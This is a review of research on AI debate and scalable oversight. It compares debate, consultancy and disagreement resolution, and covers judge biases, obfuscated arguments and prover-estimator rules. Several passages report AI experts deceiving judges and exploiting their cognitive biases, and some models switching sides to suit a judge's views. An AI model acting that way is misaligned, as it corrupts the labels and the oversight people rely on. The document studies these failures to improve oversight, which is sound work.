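- MMLU, which covers school and college subjects
- GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, here with short programs as the candidate answers
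- PrOntoQA, which consists of artificial logic problems
- TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out common falsehoods
- GPQA without the explanations

The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

| Tasks | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | better | better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
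| Nothing hidden, text only | better | better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Nothing hidden, with images | better | no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge that could read images |

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. Comparing debate with an unaided judge is a harder test. Debate passed that test where the text was hidden from the judge, but every judge did better by reading the text directly than by judging a debate about it.

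When nothing was hidden from the judges, the most relevant results are those for Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-3.5. Both judges were weaker than the debaters, as a supervisor of advanced models would be, but strong enough to use the arguments. Debate's advantage over answering unaided was significant for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) but not for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). Because four judges were compared, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence that debate helps.

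Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference on any type of task. It also didn't matter whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or one saw the other's argument first. Poor judging may be part of the reason. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-problem debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty logic. In many of these debates, the losing side had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge did not use this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, and that training them to judge would help.

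The experimenters assigned the answers in all these comparisons. To see what happens when the expert chooses, Kenton and colleagues reused the transcripts from sessions in which the expert was assigned the answer it gave when asked directly. The expert chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden texts, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

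In open consultancy, judges usually went along with the expert, whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argues for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some of the right ones. With c as the share of questions on which the expert chooses correctly,

accuracy = c × (accuracy when the expert is right) + (1 − c) × (accuracy when the expert is wrong)

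At c = 84%, a loss of one point on the right choices cancels a gain of more than five points on the wrong ones. Open consultancy therefore produced more accurate labels overall than open debate on the tasks with hidden texts. On the other tasks, open debate was about as accurate as open consultancy with the strongest judge and less accurate with weaker ones.

An opponent told to disagree will object to right and wrong answers alike, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to assess the objection on its merits. If a critic is free to agree, whether it objects is also evidence about the answer.

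### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested critics of this kind on code and logic. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it and declares it right or wrong. The two then make speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the judge sees the same solution but only the proposer speaks. This baseline is fairer than the usual one because no model has to defend a position it rejects.

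The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, and hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of example grids and produce the exact output for a new grid. The judge could see the full problem and solution.

Plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves of everything, so Elasky and colleagues scored the labels by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

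F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of solutions to which the judge rightly gave that label, FP is the number to which it wrongly gave it, and FN is the number that should have had the label but got the other one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

Gains in macro-F1 are not directly comparable with the accuracy gains in the reading experiments. Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41. A more careful judge accepts 63 of the right solutions and 12 of the wrong ones, which gives F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.65 and a macro-F1 of 0.76. If a critic then helps this judge to accept only 6 of the wrong solutions and the same 63 right ones, macro-F1 rises by more than eight points, to 0.85, while accuracy rises by six,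 from 81% to 87%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points |
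| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |

Only the three large gains are statistically significant. For the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points.

The first gain in the table depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to construct its own proof. With a simpler prompt, the same judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but barely changed in debate, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more robust estimate for that pairing. Using it, the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

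In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions after a debate than after a consultancy, and rejected about as many of the right ones. Accepting fewer wrong solutions helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to repeat the faulty reasoning, while a model not rewarded for a right solution only misses a chance to learn from it.

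The larger Qwen judge accepted wrong solutions 35 percentage points less often when it read the critic's opening than when it saw only the solution. For the Gemini judge, the drop was about 20 points. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right solutions, and the critic's opening raised its acceptance of right solutions by 33 points and of wrong ones by 8.5. The critics seem to have corrected each judge's initial bias, whether it was toward accepting or rejecting solutions.

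### Why only three judges benefited

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at telling whether a solution was right than at solving the problem, but debate did nothing in two of them. A critic therefore does not always help when checking a solution is easier than finding one.

The successful pairings were the ones in which the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain from its critic.

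Debate also helped less when the judge was a larger model. Elasky and colleagues had the 122B model, instead of the 35B model, judge the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could already find most of the errors that the critic would have pointed out.

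The judge must also check what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues examined correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that benefited had worked through it in 91% to 100% of the debates examined. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges more often just summarized what the participants had said.

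In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind. In one problem, a program had to build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one.

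Without a critic, the judge checked the program against the problem's examples, found no mistake and accepted it. The critic stated the correct minimum sum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. The judge worked out that the sum must then be at least 5, saw that the program would accept an impossible request, and rejected it. The judge only had to check a formula and trace one small input, not solve the whole problem.

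In the other case, the gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that worked for every n from 1 upwards but failed at n = 0. The critic pointed this out, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judge drew up a table that looked like a careful check, but the row for n = 0 cited a special case that the program did not contain. The program would have printed 4, which was wrong.

### What further rounds could add

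Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening speech. In the three successful pairings, this worked as well as a full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict under both formats in 94% to 99% of cases. For labelling without further training, they suggest a shorter procedure: generate an answer, have an independent critic check it once, and give both to the judge. They leave open whether rebuttals help in training debaters.

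Adding a second advocate did not provide the benefit of adding a critic. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings, two consultants each wrote and defended their own solution. Using two consultants instead of one raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points in the larger pairing, which was not statistically significant, and lowered it by a statistically significant 5.6 points in the smaller one.

This seems to conflict with Arnesen and colleagues' finding that double consultancy came close to debate. But their second consultant argued for the opposite answer and quoted passages that the judge could not otherwise see, whereas the second consultant in the code experiment defended a separate program and never looked for faults in the first one.

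One check is enough only if the judge can tell whether it is sound. A judge can trace an input such as n = 3 and s = 3 in a minute. But in the prime-counting game, the judge cannot confirm Bob's objection until several more rounds have narrowed the dispute to a single number. Questions about short stories and short programs probably rarely need that much narrowing. The lack of improvement from extra rounds may therefore be due to the questions as much as the method, and it is weaker evidence about problems too large for a judge to check in one step.

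It is also unclear how much the judge contributed. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic came within three points of the critic's own, so using the critic's opinion as the label would have worked about as well. A judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest or careless, and these critics were free to give their real opinion. The experiment shows that a judge can make use of an honest critic, but it provides much less evidence about whether a judge could resist a critic trying to mislead it.

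Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on the method. The people collecting labels would use a small set of problems with known answers to measure whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge, and would read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For questions that no expert can answer, they would have to run the audit on easier questions and hope the result also holds for the harder ones.

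The explanation rests on five pairings. Both conditions held in three of them and both failed in the other two, so we cannot tell from the data whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones, and they included both logic pairings but only one of the three code pairings. Elasky and colleagues therefore present the critic's advantage over the judge only as a hypothesis that fits their results.

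## The case against assigning experts answers they do not believe

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, most debate experimenters assign each expert an answer, so one of them has to defend a false answer. Critics say that this makes consultancy look worse than it would with a real adviser, who would be right more than half the time, and so makes debate look better by comparison. It also fills debates with arguments that neither expert believes, and one of these may mislead the judge. On this view, people who want accurate labels should let the experts choose what to argue.

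### What the fifty-fifty rule does to the score

The formula for open consultancy applies to any single expert:

accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)·d

Here p is how often the expert argues for the right answer, h is the judge's accuracy when it does, and d is the judge's accuracy when it doesn't.

When Michael and colleagues used human consultants, the dishonest ones deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges' accuracy with a dishonest consultant (d) was 0.60. Judges were right 74% of the time overall. If half the consultants were honest, judges' accuracy with an honest one (h) must have been about 0.88. Now suppose the same judges had questioned an expert who was right 90% of the time.

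| Expert is right (p) | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy from copying the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 74% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 85% | 90% |

The more reliable expert adds 11 points, which brings consultancy level with the 84% that judges achieved in the human debates. But copying the expert would work better still. In 100 questions, the judge would overrule about 11 right answers in order to catch 6 wrong ones. Copying beats judging whenever p is above

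d ÷ (1 − h + d)

which is 83% with these figures.

With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies exposed the model's dishonesty, while judges could remain doubtful about an honest answer. On these figures, making the consultant honest 90% of the time instead of 50% would lower the judges' accuracy from about 80% to 75%.

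The calculation assumes that h and d stay the same as p changes, which is unlikely. Judges who knew that the expert was right nine times in ten would presumably trust it more, which would raise h and lower d. Also, d comes from experts who were trying to deceive, and an expert who is sincerely mistaken may be harder to catch.

### An adviser that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people with an adviser of this kind. They gave each of 192 participants, recruited online, four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 freely and knew it was right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

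Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done significantly better by copying its answers, which were right 75% of the time (p = 0.007). When the model's initial answer was wrong, participants still finished with the right one in 72 of 192 cases, so d was about 0.38. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. The questions and judges differed too much for a close comparison with the 0.60 for deliberate liars, but a lower figure is what one would expect if honest mistakes are harder to spot than lies.

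Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped where the model was wrong. They also made people less inclined to follow the model in general. This is some evidence in favour of assigned arguments, since the model's case for an answer it had not chosen helped people catch its mistakes.

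Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the trial by Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had outperformed their AI assistant. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many of the successful participants may simply have answered what they knew and copied the assistant on the rest, a strategy that works only while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong.

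### Letting the expert choose, and training it to convince

If the expert's own answers are better labels than the judge's verdicts, the judge may be more useful during the expert's training than afterwards. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes this. The expert picks an answer and justifies it, the judge estimates the probability that the answer is right, and that estimate is the expert's reward. After training, the expert's answer to a new question becomes the label, with no verdict from the judge.

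Roger considered experts that might try to mislead. Training pushes even such an expert toward the answer it can argue for most convincingly. If true answers are easier to argue for, the expert will learn to choose them.

He argues that letting an expert choose which answer to defend can also beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose a judge rates arguments out of 10. Arguments for the true answer average 6 and arguments for the false one average 5, but any single rating may be unpredictably several points too high or too low. A debate compares one rating with another, so the judge does only a little better than chance. But an expert that wants high ratings and can choose its answer does best by arguing for the true one every time.

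It also helps if the expert doesn't know the judge's weaknesses. In another of Roger's examples, the judge can read quotations only in Spanish, and the expert doesn't know this. In a debate about a passage in another language, the judge has to guess. An open consultant would still argue for the truth, in case the judge can follow the evidence.

An expert that chooses its answer can also reason openly before committing to one. A debater assigned to defend a mathematical claim cannot safely start a long calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result would refute that claim. An open consultant can finish the calculation and then pick the answer the result supports.

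The example of the erratic judge assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether the judge hears it alone or with the opposing argument. Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with persuasive debaters, disputed this in a comment on the post. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge who heard only one of them might accept it. In a debate, the judge compares the two and can choose only one. If the false argument sounds better on its own, a deceptive open consultant can argue for it every time, while a randomly assigned consultant argues for it only half the time.

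Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models, because the interaction between arguments often matters, but he considered it an open question when this begins and for which tasks. In the post he gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with training, would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY. Kenton et al. and Recchia et al. tested versions of open consultancy without training the expert, so their results do not settle whether his prediction is right.

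Letting a model choose its side also doesn't guarantee that it will argue for what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put moral dilemmas and other contested questions to four models, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge whose described outlook conflicted with the model's own view. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

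These questions have no answer key, so the experiment cannot show how switching affects label accuracy. But in open consultancy the expert's choice is the label. An expert that chooses answers to suit the judge would turn the judge's existing opinions into labels, with no opponent to argue against them.

### Experts who may change their minds

Sometimes two experts already disagree, so nobody has to assign one of them an opposing answer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of handling such cases in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They had two different models answer each question independently and kept the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

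In disagreement resolution, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads their final positions and gives a verdict. In the debates, the two models started with the same pair of opposing answers as in disagreement resolution, but each had to defend its own for five rounds.

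The 620 questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma-3-4B.

| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
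| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Copying the stronger expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and test. To check whether the stronger expert had simply persuaded the weaker one, Jiang and colleagues drew a smaller sample in which each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution was still ahead in 11 of the 12 combinations, by 8 to 32 points.

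Even the debaters in this experiment began with answers they had chosen themselves. The comparison therefore tests whether experts should be free to concede, and provides little evidence about the harm of giving a model an answer it has rejected from the start. However, a debater that realised its answer was wrong still had to defend it, which may partly explain why debate scored lower than double consultancy.

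The judge contributed very little to disagreement resolution. When the experts reached agreement, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so in practice the experts chose the label, much as in multi-agent debates that end in a vote. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about 3 points worse for the stronger ones.

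Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude was right on 63.6% of the questions on which it and GPT-4o disagreed. After the two deliberated, only about 38% of the labels were right, compared with about 57% under double consultancy. In the balanced sample, accuracy after deliberation was 34% to 36%, whereas picking one of the two experts at random would have given about 50%. On these questions, the expert that was right must have given up its answer during discussion more often than the expert that was wrong.

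The experts' confidence was little help in detecting this. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and measured its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so discarding low-confidence agreements would remove few of the false labels.

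### When the expert might mislead

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that disagreement resolution and debate are similarly vulnerable to dishonest experts. Defenders of assigned answers worry mainly about experts that may be dishonest. If a model tells the truth on routine questions and lies on a few that matter to it, its average reliability is little guide to its answers on those few, where the judge's accuracy is d however high p is overall.

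Assigning the wrong answer half the time gives researchers enough cases to measure d. Of the 96 human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, only about 10 would have involved a wrong answer if the consultants had been right 90% of the time. A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments wrote in reply to Roger that the equal split was a way to compare methods, and that nobody intended to answer real questions that way.

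*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that accuracy is the wrong measure for this purpose. Copying a model that is already truthful would beat any method that relies on a weak judge, but it would amount to no oversight at all. The benchmark instead measures how much more reward an expert gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a consultant's advantage from honesty is

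h − (1 − d) = h + d − 1

Honest human consultants persuaded the judge 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, a difference of 0.48. Honest human debaters won 84% of the time and dishonest ones 16%, a difference of 0.68. Each difference is twice the method's accuracy under equal assignment, minus one. The accuracy figures of 74% for consultancy and 84% for debate are therefore better read as measures of how strongly each method rewards honesty than as forecasts of how accurate the labels would be with a real adviser.

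A debater can also choose its own answer and still face an opponent. The same researcher suggested that a model trained through debate should choose the answer it expects to win with, then defend it against the next most likely one. The opponent would still have to argue for an answer it might not believe, but the method would no longer treat the two answers as equally likely at the start.

An assigned opponent is most useful when both experts make the same mistake, because cooperating experts would then have no disagreement to resolve. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which one expert was right, so their results do not show how often experts would share a mistake in a real set of unlabelled questions.

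In the experiments with assigned answers, the expert misleads because someone told it to. The experts in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues make honest mistakes. None of these experiments tests the case Roger and Khan disagree about, where training has made the expert as convincing as possible, and the expert picks its own side and wants the judge to be wrong.

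## The case that judges' own errors end up in the labels

A debater who knows which mistakes the judge tends to make can win with a bad argument for the false answer. Critics who make this point accept that debate gives judges more evidence, but they note that a verdict reflects only what persuaded the judge. If people reliably fall for a certain kind of argument, the labels will reliably favour whichever answer that argument supports.

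### Random mistakes and predictable ones

The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they follow a pattern as well as on how many there are. Suppose judges label 1,000 questions about which of two medicines is safer, and get 800 right. In 200 of the questions, the more dangerous medicine is a herbal remedy. If the judges' mistakes are random, about 160 of those 200 labels are right and 40 are wrong. A model trained on the labels can still learn that these remedies are more dangerous, and may end up more accurate than the labels.

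Now suppose the judges always assume that herbal remedies are safe but get all the other questions right. The labels are again 80% accurate, but all 200 labels on herbal remedies are wrong. A model trained on them learns the judges' assumption, and collecting more labels only reinforces it.

A debater's rewards differ in the same way. If 20% of verdicts are wrong at random, arguing for the truth wins 80% of the time on every kind of question and lying wins 20%, so honesty is always the better strategy. If the errors are all on the 200 questions about herbal remedies, arguing for the truth loses on every one of those and wins on the other 800. An accuracy figure such as the 84% that human debates reached could come from either pattern.

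### Biasing styles in detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for predictable errors in people's verdicts. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the story had suspected most. Both debaters had the full story, but the judges saw only the debate. Each debater described the case, made an accusation, and then gave a rebuttal.

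The 68 debates consisted of a plain version for each story and 64 variants. In each variant, one side's accusation and rebuttal used a style that plays on a known weakness in human judgement. The side accusing the culprit used the style in half of the variants, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half, so Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

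Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by naming the culprit. The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Weakness in judgement | Shift towards the side using the style | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting longer arguments | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Giving too much weight to early information | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
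| Trusting technical language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Overlooking fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a significant effect, and the differences between styles could easily be due to chance. The largest estimate, for longer arguments, is the hardest to interpret because those arguments contained an extra supporting reason. A judge who gave that reason some weight was not necessarily making a mistake.

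The side that spoke first won 67% of the debates in which it used a biasing style and 50% of those in which its opponent did. Moving the style from one side to the other therefore changed about one verdict in six. The 8.6-point figure is half of this 17-point difference because it measures the shift from a debate in which neither side has the advantage.

Liu and colleagues showed each variant to six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the style and none moved away. Debaters who adopted one of these styles without such filtering would probably gain less. But people collecting labels might apply a similar filter unintentionally. For example, Khan and colleagues had a model pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts, which would favour any style that sways that model.

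The judges were also bad at this task, with an average accuracy of about 52%. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Because little separated the two accusations, style could influence the judges more than it would in debates with clearer evidence. The first speaker won 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, which looks like a bias towards whoever speaks first. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story and there were only four stories, so the accusations that came first may just have been more plausible.

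Some judges seem to have resisted the styles. The 30% who could later say which side was biased had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a bias may protect against it. But judges were asked this after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have decided against it.

### When an opponent cancels a bias

Only one side in each of these debates used a biasing style, and its opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain version of the debate. The opponent was therefore rebutting the plain argument, which the judge never saw, and could not point out the jargon or the fallacy in the biased one. The experiment shows that having an opponent is not enough to remove a bias, but it did not test what happens when the opponent can respond to the bias or use it too.

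A simple model helps with the second possibility. Suppose that

odds of a right verdict = E × S^(u − w)

where E is the odds when neither side uses the style, S is the factor by which the style multiplies its user's odds, u is 1 if the debater for the right answer uses it and 0 otherwise, and w is the same for the debater for the wrong answer. If judges are normally right 80% of the time, E is 4. If the style raises an even chance to 58.6%, S is about 1.4.

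| Who uses the style | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 80% |
| Only the debater for the wrong answer | 74% |
| Only the debater for the right answer | 85% |
| Both sides | 80% |

When both sides use the style, neither gains an advantage from it. Two copies of one model, both trying to win, would probably both discover it. Khan and colleagues swapped the order of the two sides, which cancels any preference judges have for the side that comes first.

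E is constant in the model, but it may not be in practice. If a debater has 150 words and uses half of them on jargon, fewer are left for quotations. When both sides do this, the judge learns less about the story and E falls towards 1. The style no longer favours either answer, but the verdicts become more random. Training can overcome random errors more easily than systematic ones, but they still make the labels less reliable.

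Two debaters do not always benefit equally from a judge's weakness. *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, published by Legal Futures, describes a test in which a model prosecutor and a model defender argued before a model judge. Across 20 systems, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the more extreme contests. If both debaters are copies of one model, they are equally skilled overall, but on a particular question the one defending the false answer may still have better material for a misleading appeal.

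A judge's bias does not cancel out at all when it favours an answer instead of a style. A judge who assumes that herbal remedies are safe gives an advantage to the debater defending one. The opponent cannot use the same assumption and has to persuade the judge to give it up.

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges rate each side's evidence, logic and replies before they decide, as some courts and debating competitions do. Participants who explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. This is a correlation, and some debates may have contained clearer physical evidence than others, but it suggests testing whether focusing on physical evidence makes judges more accurate.

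### Flaws that neither debater can find

An opponent can expose a false argument only by finding what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that even an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is false sometimes cannot find the flaw.

They designed rules against several simpler tricks. To stop debaters from evading questions, they made each side commit to a set of claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they proposed saving a copy of the debater that made it. The opponent could then question the copy, which would have no access to the rest of the debate.

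They had no such rule for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false answer in which almost every step is true. Both debaters know that some step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no factors can split the claim into two statements, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. In the prime-counting game, Bob could always pick the half with the wrong count because in theory he had unlimited computing power. Without it, he has to guess at every split.

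The honest debater can say that there must be a flaw somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about any long argument for the truth. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other doubts. Checking a few steps will rarely help. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a flaw in the proof for the quick test would be much easier to find. But in the physics debates, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. They also wrote out partial honest arguments for comparison, which had 20 to 30 steps and were less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on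 a single step, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

If nothing in the transcript settles the question, the verdict depends on how far the judge trusts long arguments in general. The labels will then err in a consistent direction, toward accepting false arguments if the judge is trusting or rejecting true ones if the judge is suspicious.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. Random checking can find them if the argument is short, or if its conclusion would hold unless many of its steps were wrong. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

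Michael and colleagues reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. This is expected, since their stories averaged only about 28,000 characters. They chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, but a handful of passages was still usually enough. Their dishonest consultants often kept evidence from the judge, but an opponent who had read the story could have supplied it. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent does not have the missing piece either. The result is therefore reassuring about questions that a short text can settle, but it provides little evidence about long chains of reasoning.

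### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest debater does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument for it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable the subclaims are. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim too. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim.

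In each round Alice receives, and Bob loses,

weight × a × (v − p)

Here p is the probability that Bob gave the current claim in the previous round, and a is 1 if Alice says that p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. In the final round, v is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, v is also 1 or 0, but it depends on what Bob's new probabilities for the subclaims imply about the current claim. So Bob loses points if he contradicts himself and Alice correctly says whether p was too low or too high. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest Alice can recover the points she loses to a Bob who lies at first.

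Suppose that Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and that neither side knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is certainly false and still give each of them a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, it is true nine times out of ten, and she gains 0.1. Once in ten times it is false, and she loses 0.9. If a person judges the subclaim immediately, her average gain is

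0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. The obfuscated argument doesn't help her, because she would have to know where the flaw is to use it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win under these rules if two conditions hold. First, she must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If no subclaim has more than a probability ε of being wrong, then

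probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

and the argument is more stable the smaller ρ is. Their example is the claim that most studies support a certain drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to be true, each step can have only a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion can still be certain to fail, as in the example above. In that case ρ is 10.

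Stability also determines how much training is needed. In a debate with four rounds of ten subclaims each, an opponent who picks subclaims at random would follow the one path to the flaw about once in 10,000 debates. With ρ at 4, the new rules need on the order of 4⁴, or 256, debates to give a useful training signal.

If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she loses. Such debates would therefore tend to reject true answers that depend on long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims. The labels would still contain a systematic error, although its direction is known in advance.

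The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires that each round have few subclaims, because the size of the Bob in the proof grows exponentially with their number. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. That version is still purely theoretical and includes no experiments that train language models under these rules.

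### Human answers that are wrong in unknown places

In prover-estimator debate, a person makes the final judgement, and the theory assumes that judgement is correct. Irving points out that people who share a bias can reach the wrong conclusion even if they answer every question in the tree of arguments. A debate, which follows only one path through the tree, would reproduce the error.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving asks how a debate might tolerate such errors. Asking more people the same question reduces random errors but not systematic ones, so when errors are systematic, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions that people answer correctly.

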